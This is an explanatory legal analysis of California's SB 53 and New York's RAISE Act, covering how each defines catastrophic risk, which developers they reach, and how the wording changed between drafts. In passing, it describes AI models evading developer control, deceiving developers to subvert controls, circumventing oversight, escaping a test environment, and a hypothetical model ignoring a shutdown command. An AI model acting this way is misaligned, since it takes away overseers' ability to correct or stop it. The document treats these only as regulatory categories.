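# The three catastrophic risk prongs in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

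## What the two laws require and where the definition of catastrophic risk fits

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws that regulate the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Both require large companies that build these models to publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". They also require all developers of these models, regardless of size, to report certain serious incidents to the state. SB 53's formal name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and RAISE stands for Responsible AI Safety and Education.

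Both laws hang on one definition. In plain words, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a disaster above a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, and it must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things (the "prongs"):

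- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (the weapons prong).
- With no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it (the autonomous conduct prong).
- It evades the control of its developer or user (the evading control prong).

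A few exclusions narrow this further, such as one for information that people can already get elsewhere in much the same form. Apart from numerals and punctuation, the wording is the same in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the California act, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026).

A risk qualifies only if it meets the size threshold and falls under one of the three prongs, but short summaries tend to omit this. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), for example, lists 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, and more than $1 billion of theft or damage as though any one of them were enough. Under the statutory text, a model that could help someone poison at most ten people poses no catastrophic risk. A bad model output that costs a utility $3 billion doesn't count either,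 unless the model's conduct falls under one of the three prongs.

The definition of catastrophic risk determines what a developer's mandatory plan must cover. Both statutes define a "frontier AI framework" as the documented protocols a developer uses to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A framework can therefore comply without addressing discriminatory hiring or election deception, but it looks incomplete if it skips models that evade control, even if it covers weapons and hacking at length.

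### Which developers the laws reach

Coverage depends first on whether a model is a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data, built for general output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) or other material modification. For example, if a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither stage alone exceeds the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model.

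A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or started to. The computing power they intend to use also counts, so they can qualify when training begins, before there is a finished model to test.

A frontier model that another firm fine-tunes remains a frontier model, because the computing power from the original training run still counts toward its total. If the fine-tuning takes little computing power, the second firm probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because that definition is based on computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The wording is not clear enough to rely on this reading without legal advice, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* recommends a closer look at any fine-tuning or material modification.

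The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a common owner with it. All revenue counts, not only revenue from AI. A small lab inside a big conglomerate is therefore "large", while a start-up that sold little the year before is not, even if it has spent billions on training.

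Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that only five to eight companies fall under SB 53, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that must register in New York.

The two laws differ slightly in geographic scope. RAISE applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. SB 53 has no express geographic limit, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* raises the possibility that SB 53 reaches developers outside California.

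SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list does not include "catastrophic risk". In New York, the office that runs the RAISE Act will issue an annual report from 2028 that includes recommended updates to any part of the act.

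### Which duties fall on whom

| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
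| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Large only | Large only |
| Summarise catastrophic risk assessments in the transparency report | Large only | Large only |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large only | Large only |
| Refrain from retaliating against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks | All frontier developers | No such duty |
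| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | No such duty | Large only |

In both states, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for breaking these duties, so smaller developers owe some duties that carry no fine under these acts. Secondary sources sometimes confuse the tiers. The law firm Davis Polk, in an otherwise careful summary of RAISE, assigns incident reporting to "large developers" in one passage, but the act itself, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, puts that duty on "a frontier developer", with no revenue test.

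### How the definition works through the duties

The term "catastrophic risk" comes up at nearly every step for a large developer, from training a model to reporting that something went wrong. Suppose a large developer's new model seems unusually good at virology.

The developer first needs a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability, fixed in advance, at which it will assess the model more closely or add safeguards. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and these thresholds may have several tiers. The virology developer might set a low tier at the ability to help a biology student with routine laboratory problems, and a high tier at the ability to give that student the practical help a specialist could give with a dangerous pathogen.

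The developer then has to assess the model's abilities, mostly through model evaluation, which means running the model on tasks chosen to reveal whether it has the ability in question. For biology, the tasks might be troubleshooting questions that working virologists can answer. For hacking, the model might try to break into a mock network. Evaluators generally try to measure the most a model can do, because a model that refuses a task or lacks the right software tools during the test can look weaker than it is.

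Uplift is how much a model improves what a person can do, compared with what the same person could do using other resources. Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and 10 succeed. Another 100 have the model as well, and 25 succeed. The uplift is 15 percentage points. A model may know a great deal of biology and still give little uplift if a search engine would have helped the novices as much, so test scores alone don't show how much danger a model adds. The statutory definition doesn't use the word "uplift," but its exclusion for publicly accessible information calls for a related comparison between the model's output and what people could find elsewhere.

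The framework must describe how the developer applies mitigations if the results reach a threshold. For example, the developer might block certain biological requests or limit access to vetted customers. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and the adequacy of those mitigations when deciding whether to deploy the model or use it extensively in-house.

"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Giving the model to outside testers before launch is therefore not deployment.

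The developer publishes the transparency report before or when it deploys the model. A large developer's report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, how much third-party evaluators were involved, and what else it did to meet the framework. A system card, the technical document that many developers already issue with a new model, can serve as the report if it contains all this.

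A company can also run a powerful model internally for months without deploying it, and both laws address this separately. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, unless it follows another permitted schedule. These go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and, in New York, to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Neither state's public records law gives the public access to the summaries.

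The last step is incident reporting. Both acts list the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Two depend on the definition of catastrophic risk: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The other two are loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to, or theft of, a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). These count only if someone died or suffered bodily injury, but they don't require a catastrophic risk.

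A mistake about the definition therefore affects the steps that follow. If the virology developer reads the weapons prong too narrowly, it may set no threshold for the relevant ability. It then has no result to compare with a threshold and no reason to add a safeguard. Its transparency report can accurately describe everything it did and still omit the danger.

### The state names the harm and the developer draws the line

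Neither law bans a capability or sets a capability threshold. Under these two acts alone, a developer may train and release a model that gives expert-level help with pathogens, provided that it keeps the commitments in its framework and meets the publication and reporting duties. The figure of 10^26 operations determines which developers have duties and doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion describe the size of the harm, and the developer must work out what level of capability could lead to that harm.

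California's legislators chose this approach knowingly. A State Assembly committee's analysis described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" built on transparency, and as much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that SB 53 leaves the design of risk management to the companies because they hold much of the technical expertise, while giving government bodies powers to verify what the companies claim. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

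A company can set its threshold just above whatever it plans to sell. The statutes discourage this to some extent, because the developer must publish its framework, comply with it and publicly justify any material change, and a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is also a violation. But neither act expressly lets an agency reject a threshold for being too high. New York comes closer, since DIGIT may make rules to implement the act, and a new state-backed research centre will help it review the frameworks that companies submit. It is unclear how far such rules could go towards setting thresholds.

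Newsom now wants stronger rules. On 18 November 2026 he released expert recommendations under which the state, rather than companies, would set baseline standards, independent testers would check models throughout development, and officials could order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills on these proposals from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Until one passes, each developer will continue to set its own standards.

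### When each law takes effect

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature pass agreed changes, known in New York as a chapter amendment. She signed that amendment on 27 March 2026. It repealed the article she had signed in December and replaced it with one much closer to California's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers operating in New York must register with the state by that date.

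## Finding the text in force and comparing the two laws

The RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 and the version that replaced it through the chapter amendment of March 2026 are both article 44-B of New York's General Business Law. Both put their definitions in section 1420, so anyone who looks up the section by number could find either. The December version defines "critical harm" and doesn't contain the term "catastrophic risk".

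The New York State Senate website has the correct text, with a note that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A page on the legal research site Counsel Stack, *§ 1420. Definitions*, reproduces the December text instead, with an effective date of 19 March 2026. The December act was due to take effect that day, the ninetieth after it became law, and Hochul didn't sign the amendment postponing it until 27 March. The December text may therefore have been in force, on paper, for about a week. This probably has no practical effect now, but it explains how a statute database could end up with the wrong version.

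A page's vocabulary is the quickest way to tell which version of the RAISE Act it describes. The December text uses "critical harm", "large developers" and "safety and security protocol", while the current text uses "catastrophic risk", "large frontier developers" and "frontier AI framework". Bill numbers also help, since the original act is S 6953-B and A 6453-B and the amendment is S 8828.

The text in force is easier to identify in California, because SB 53 has had only one enacted version. Its main definition of catastrophic risk is in section 22757.11(c) of the Business and Professions Code. But the legislature rewrote the bill several times before passing it, and summaries of the earlier drafts are still online.

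### The three definitions side by side

The first column below follows AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act. The second follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that both houses passed in June 2025. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

| | SB 53, section 22757.11(c) | Original RAISE, section 1420(7) | Amended RAISE, section 1420(3) |
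|---|---|---|---|
| Defined term | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | At least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Developer's part in the harm | "Materially contribute" | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" |
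| Number of incidents | A single incident | No limit | A single incident |
| Weapons | Model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon |
| Autonomous conduct | A cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | What would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with "no meaningful human intervention" | A cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
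| Evading control | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Not a route to critical harm | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| Exclusions | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; harm from combined software to which the model did not materially contribute | None of these | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; harm from combined software to which the model did not materially contribute |

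The first and third columns match prong for prong. Each state also has a separate section that excludes losses in equity value from property damage. A developer can therefore assess its model once for both definitions, unless a court or regulator in one state later interprets the same words differently.

### What the original New York definition covered

The original act set a higher casualty threshold. An attack that a model materially enabled, and that killed 60 people but did little financial damage, was not a critical harm. The same attack now exceeds the size threshold. But the original had no single-incident rule, so a developer could not object that the losses came from several separate events.

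The two routes to harm were broader than today's first two prongs. The weapons route applied if someone created or used a weapon and the developer's use, storage or release of the model materially enabled the harm. The model didn't have to provide expert-level help. The crime route covered any offence in New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as soliciting or aiding such an offence. Arson, for example, would have qualified, but it isn't one of the four crimes in the current text.

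A special rule limited this breadth when another person inflicted the harm, for example by using a weapon. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities. It also had to be possible to prevent or mitigate that conduct through a different design, better security or better safety protocols. The amended act has no such test, but it includes a clause, absent from SB 53, that preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that someone else may be responsible for the harm.

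The original act addressed evasion of control in its testing requirements. A large developer had to describe how it tested whether its model could evade the control of its developer or user "in a manner that would increase the risk of critical harm", but the harm itself still had to come through a weapon or a crime. Suppose a model gets around its operator's shutdown command and keeps running a chemical plant, and a leak kills 120 people. Under the original definition, this was a critical harm only if a human who did the same would have committed a crime requiring at least gross negligence. The current definition has no such condition if the model's conduct counts as evading control.

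The original act's definition of "critical harm" could also determine whether a product was legal, because the act banned large developers from releasing any frontier model whose release would pose an unreasonable risk of such harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of the chapter amendment, contains no such prohibition.

### How the wording developed

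The definition goes back to SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. This table follows three features that changed between drafts.

| Version | Size of harm | Human involvement in the model's conduct | Evading control as a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Mass casualties, or $500 million except for weapons | Model acts "autonomously" | No |
| SB 1047, final version, 2024 | Mass casualties, or $500 million except for weapons | "Limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | No |
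| RAISE, first version, March 2025 | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | "Limited human intervention" | No |
| RAISE, final version, June 2025 | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | "No meaningful human intervention" | No, but part of testing |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 people, or more than $1 billion | "Limited human intervention" | Yes |
| SB 53, enacted September 2025, and amended RAISE | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Yes |

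An early version of SB 1047 defined a "hazardous capability" as a model's ability to enable certain harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without such a model, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The harms were mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage from a model autonomously doing something that would be a crime if a human did it, and other threats of comparable severity.

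By June 2024 the term was "critical harm". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the same four categories with some changes. Mass casualties now also counted for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, and the autonomous crimes had to be serious or violent felonies. The committee's summary of the definition omits the earlier comparison with what people could do without the model. SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information brought back a similar idea.

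ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that the cyberattack category in the final version of SB 1047 covered cases where a model gives someone precise instructions for an attack. The bill also kept an open-ended category for harms of comparable severity, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. SB 53, the current law, has neither provision, so its list of harms is closed.

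SB 1047 did not list evading control among its critical harms. The closest provision was its definition of a safety incident, which included a model acting other than at a user's request and the escape of a model's weights. In the findings of *SB 1047*, the California Legislature did warn of future AI that is "not properly subject to human controls", but the danger it went on to name was the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

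Newsom's objections to the bill he vetoed were mostly about which models it covered. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, and wanted regulation based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reprints passages of his veto message. In those passages, he didn't dispute the list of harms, and he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

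He then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its final report, in June 2025, advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning any risk these models present beyond those society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. It also found that evidence that models contribute to CBRN risks from novices and to loss of control concerns had grown even since its March draft. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, quoted that finding in a press release on the California State Senate website.

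In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the marginal risk test to justify all three prongs, arguing that each describes a capability that would once have required expert-level knowledge. A search engine might help someone find the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model could guide them through making one. This argument works well for weapons and hacking, but less well for evading control, which was never a skill that separated human experts from novices. For that prong, the committee relied more on a model's ability to act with little or no human prompting, and the working group's finding on loss of control seems to be the better support.

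**From July to September 2025.** In July, SB 53 used two definitions where it now uses one. A catastrophic risk had to arise from an incident "involving a dangerous capability", and a separate definition listed four such capabilities. According to the July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), these were the ability to:

- give expert-level assistance with a CBRN weapon
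- conduct or assist in a cyberattack
- engage, with limited human intervention, in what would be extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony
- evade the control of the developer or user

The Assembly amended the bill on 2 and 5 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The committee's September analysis describes the result as "collapsing" dangerous capabilities into catastrophic risk. The resulting definition is also narrower in several ways, which the word "collapsing" does not convey.

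The biggest change from the July text is probably that the enacted text no longer covers assistance with cyberattacks. Under the July text, a model that helped a human hacker had a dangerous capability, however closely the hacker directed it. Under the enacted text, the model itself has to carry out the cyberattack, with no meaningful human oversight. The enacted text also covers fewer crimes, replacing "serious or violent felony", a category that in California includes arson and kidnapping, with murder and assault. The harm must now arise from a single incident, whereas the July text also allowed for a "scheme, or course of conduct".

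One change broadened the bill by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50. The committee's September list of amendments doesn't mention this, perhaps because it lists ways the bill became narrower.

The amendments also added the exclusions for publicly accessible information and lawful federal activity, and removed foundation models that don't meet the computing threshold. The definition now refers to a model "doing" one of three things, where it used to refer to what a model has the capacity to do. California's law still requires thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but it no longer lists those capabilities.

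Summaries of RAISE disagree about human involvement, so that column in the table above matters. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (July 2025) gives "limited human intervention". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives "no meaningful human intervention", which is what the legislature passed. Morgan Lewis seems to have worked from the first version of the bill, which is on the New York State Senate website. That would also explain why its summary covers harm from a developer's "creation" of a model, another word that legislators removed before the vote.

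The stricter wording covers less conduct. Suppose a criminal chooses a target, starts a model on a week-long attack and checks on it twice. The old wording would arguably cover the attack, because the human intervention was limited. Under the new wording, a developer could argue that the attack falls outside the prong because choosing the target was meaningful intervention.

California's enacted phrase combines "oversight, intervention, or supervision" from SB 1047 with "no meaningful" from New York's June 2025 bill. This suggests but doesn't prove that California's drafters borrowed from both. New York then adopted the California phrase when it amended RAISE.

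### Where the two laws still differ

California has a second definition of catastrophic risk in its whistleblower protections, at section 1107 of the Labor Code. It is nearly identical to the main definition, but uses "foundation model" wherever the main one uses "frontier model". The developer must still be a frontier developer, but the model can be any of its foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

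Suppose a company has one frontier model and also sells a smaller one. An employee finds that the smaller model gives expert-level help with nerve agents. The main definition doesn't cover this, so the company's framework doesn't have to address it. The employee may still have protection for reporting it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. This protection applies only if the employee's job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety as a result of a catastrophic risk.

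The wider reach could be left over from July, when the whole bill covered foundation models. But the chapter's title also refers to "Catastrophic Risks in AI Foundation Models", which makes an oversight less likely. The Labor Code also has its own definition of a critical safety incident. It includes theft of a model's weights that leads to property damage or loss, while the main definition requires death or bodily injury.

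New York has no counterpart to any of this. The first version of RAISE protected employees who disclosed a risk of critical harm, but the version that passed did not, and the chapter amendment didn't restore the protection.

The findings at the start of each act also differ. Both legislatures found that advanced AI systems developed without care could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. Only California's finding includes the sources of those risks, "malicious uses and malfunctions", and three examples: AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

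Findings impose no duties, but courts sometimes use them to interpret unclear provisions. California's findings would help someone argue that loss of control was a central concern of the act. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the New York amendment contains no such instruction. The phrase "AI-enabled hacking" in California's findings naturally includes a human criminal using a model as a tool, but the definition requires a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a general finding is unlikely to override that condition.

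A more practical difference is who can change or clarify the definition of "catastrophic risk". California's yearly review of definitions leaves out that term. The July version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, but it still left "catastrophic risk" to the legislature. Under the enacted law, the Office of Emergency Services can make regulations only to designate federal rules that developers may follow in place of the state's incident reporting rules.

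DIGIT's rulemaking power in New York is broader and extends to additional reporting and publication requirements. DIGIT probably can't lower the fifty-person figure, since the legislature wrote it into the statute, but it might be able to explain what counts as meaningful oversight or evading control. It can recommend changes to the statute but can't make them.

No California agency has express power to issue that kind of explanation, so the courts there will have to interpret the definition. Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, but an employee can sue over retaliation under the Labor Code. A court could therefore first interpret the three prongs in an employment dispute, using the Labor Code's version of the definition.

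Outside the definition, New York requires more detail in the framework and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, against California's 15 days.

### Mistakes to look for in summaries

The Morgan Lewis and Hunton summaries describe the original New York act, so neither is a guide to the current one, though Hunton's wording was accurate at the time. Neither includes the third prong, evading control, because it wasn't in the original definition of critical harm. A compliance plan based on them would set its casualty threshold at 100 and could treat evading control as a minor part of testing.

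Summaries of SB 53 also confuse its drafts with the enacted law. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes the four dangerous capabilities and the Attorney General's power to redefine "large developer" as parts of the act, but legislators removed both before passing it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* uses "foundation model" where the main definition uses "frontier model". It also describes a risk that the model's development or use "will result in" the harm, which suggests a more direct link than the statute's "materially contribute".

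Even the Assembly committee's September analysis mixes up versions of the two bills. It gives the new definition correctly near the beginning, but later uses "large developer", "foundation model" and "damage to rights in money or property", which are from the July version. Its comparison with RAISE includes whistleblower penalties that were in New York's first version but not in the one that passed.

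*California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, wrongly refers to a "large frontier developer's" activities and to a "foundation frontier model". Neither phrase is in SB 53's definition. They look like the result of copying a marked-up bill without its strikethroughs, since the July text had "large developer's" and "foundation model", and the final text replaced "large" and "foundation" with "frontier". The extra "large" implies that only a large company's model can pose a catastrophic risk, so a smaller developer might wrongly conclude that it never has to report harm from such a risk.

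In both states, the third prong ends with the words "developer or user" and omits two conditions found in the definition of a critical safety incident. Under that definition, a model's deception of its developer counts as an incident only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Adding the increased-risk condition to the third prong would make the definition of catastrophic risk circular, because evading control would be a catastrophic risk only if it increased catastrophic risk. Adding the evaluation condition would let a developer disregard any evasion that its own tests were designed to reveal, even though those tests are where it is most likely to find the problem before anyone gets hurt.

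## Testing for scale, causation and the exclusions

A risk must meet the same test of scale and causation under all three prongs. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. Three exclusions remove some risks that would otherwise qualify.

Neither act defines "foreseeable", "material", "materially contribute", "serious injury" or "single incident", which leaves much of the test open to argument. The numbered cases below are illustrations, not court decisions. In each one, the model's conduct is assumed to fall under one of the prongs.

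### A foreseeable and material risk

The test concerns risk, so it can be met before any harm occurs. A developer can face a catastrophic risk from a model it has never released. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that Scott Wisor, policy director of the nonprofit Secure AI, testified on a similar Illinois bill that three leading companies had reported that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. If that help is expert-level, those companies may have a catastrophic risk to manage even if nobody ever uses their models to build a weapon.

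A worrying ability counts only if there is a plausible path from it to harm on this scale. Suppose a model can talk a bank customer into handing over a password. To cause $1 billion in losses in a single incident, it would have to reach a huge number of customers at once, get past the banks' fraud checks and move the money before anyone froze it. The ability may belong in the framework if an assessor can describe how that might happen, but it falls outside the definition if the path depends on something nobody could plausibly do.

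Neither act sets a probability above which a risk is "material". Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will contribute to an attack. If "material" refers only to likelihood, the developer might dismiss this as too remote. But if likelihood must be weighed together with the size of the harm, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 20,000 deaths could be material even if the same chance of 60 deaths is not. The legislative findings favour weighing the two together, since they call for due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" in both AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act.

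The definition doesn't set a period for measuring the risk either. A chance of 1 in 1,000 a year comes to about 1 in 100 over ten years, so a developer can make the same risk look smaller by choosing a shorter period.

It is also unclear whether to measure the risk before or after safeguards. A developer might claim that its model poses no catastrophic risk because its filters block dangerous requests. The framework provisions suggest measuring the risk before safeguards, since they require developers to set thresholds for capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk and then apply mitigations based on the results. Filters also wouldn't stop someone who stole the model's weights and ran them elsewhere.

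"Foreseeable" could mean what the developer actually foresaw or what a reasonable developer in its position would have foreseen. The second reading is more likely, because the first would let a company avoid foreseeing anything by not testing its models.

California's legislators softened the finding behind the definition. The July draft cited "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the July hearing. The enacted finding refers only to "concern". A developer could cite that change to argue that the legislature didn't treat any of these risks as proven. But a risk can be foreseeable without being proven, and it would be hard to call loss of control unforeseeable when the findings give it as an example.

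Before SB 53 passed, three business groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) objected to this kind of vagueness in the "specific and substantial danger" test for whistleblowers. They argued that the law needed a bright line because researchers may disagree significantly about what counts as a risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the September hearing, reprints their letter.

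The acts give some protection to a developer whose careful judgment turns out to be wrong, because their ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that concludes a risk is immaterial should therefore write down the probability, period and safeguards it assumed.

### The developer's part in the harm

The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Only "deploy" has a definition, but the four words together cover most of a model's life:

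- **Development:** a model gets out of its test environment during training and attacks an outside network.
- **Storage:** thieves steal the weights from a poorly secured server and use the model in an attack.
- **Use:** the company gives the model wide access to its own systems, and it starts acting against instructions.
- **Deployment:** a customer uses the released model to cause the harm.

Giving a model to outside testers isn't deployment, but the risk can still fall within the definition because the developer's development or use of the model may have contributed to any harm it causes during the test.

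A developer's contribution to a risk is harder to judge when someone else modifies its released model. The three business groups wanted SB 53 to end a developer's obligations once an unaffiliated party had substantially modified its model. The definition has no such cut-off, and "deploy" includes making a model available for modification. If a developer publishes its weights knowing that people routinely remove safeguards, it should probably count the risk from the modified version. The developer's contribution is weaker if the other party added the dangerous ability through its own extensive training.

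A model can clearly "materially contribute" to a harm without being its only cause, but how large the contribution must be is uncertain. On the loosest reading, any contribution that is more than trivial might be enough. On the strictest, the harm would have to be impossible, or at least much harder to bring about, without the developer's model. The early draft of SB 1047 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed came close to the stricter reading with its "significantly more difficult" test. The current definition has no equivalent test, which gives some support to the looser reading.

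Suppose a group is trying to make a chemical weapon. If a model only translates the rental agreement for their van, its contribution is trivial. If it solves a production problem they had been stuck on for months, its contribution is material on almost any reading. The case is harder if the model gives them expert advice they could also have got, with more effort, from a chemist they know. A developer could argue that the group would have succeeded anyway, but the model still helped with an essential step.

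Paraphrases tend to change this part of the test. Goodwin, a law firm, describes a risk that a developer's use of a model "could cause" the harm. "Could" is looser than the statutory "will", but "cause" suggests a closer link than "materially contribute". A Vox article, partly reposted as QOSHE's *What is the worst-case scenario for AI?* (2025), describes the model as playing a meaningful role and predicts that the courts will work out how to determine fault. "Fault" is a little misleading, because the acts impose civil penalties for failures such as missing documents, false statements and broken framework commitments, rather than for causing the disaster itself.

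### Counting people and property

| Illustration | What counts | Above the size threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 people die and 25 suffer serious injuries | 55 people | Yes, on the natural reading |
| Exactly 50 people die | 50 people | No |
| 40 people suffer serious injuries and a fire destroys $800 million of property | 40 people; $800 million | No |
| A ransomware attack destroys $700 million of property, and the victim's shares lose $900 million in value | $700 million | No |
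| A model steals $1.2 billion worth of shares | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| A cyberattack destroys $700 million of property and costs the victim $400 million in sales | $700 million or $1.1 billion | Unclear |

The threshold is "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", so the 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries count together, and the total of 55 meets it. Someone could argue that the words require either more than 50 deaths or more than 50 serious injuries. That reading is strained, and it would exclude an incident that killed 50 people and seriously injured another 50.

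The casualty threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so summaries that leave out injuries are wrong. The synopsis in the September committee analysis, for example, describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". An incident that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would meet the threshold.

Neither act defines how severe an injury must be to count as "serious". Both use "serious physical injury" in the rule on reporting imminent dangers within 24 hours, but the definition of catastrophic risk omits "physical", which leaves some room to argue that severe psychological injury counts. Disease almost certainly counts, since it would be odd to list biological weapons but exclude people they made gravely ill without killing. The definition doesn't limit where the victims live.

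The difference between 50 and 51 casualties matters less in a risk assessment than after an event, because no developer can forecast casualties that precisely. If an assessor thinks an attack would probably harm between 20 and 200 people, the scenario is large enough to consider, even if the most likely figure is 40.

Both acts define property as "tangible or intangible". Intangible property could include data, software, patents and perhaps a rival developer's model weights. If a model copies those weights, the rival still has them and might struggle to show that it has lost property. The rival would have to argue that copying damaged the weights by making them less valuable. Neither act explains how to value intangible property.

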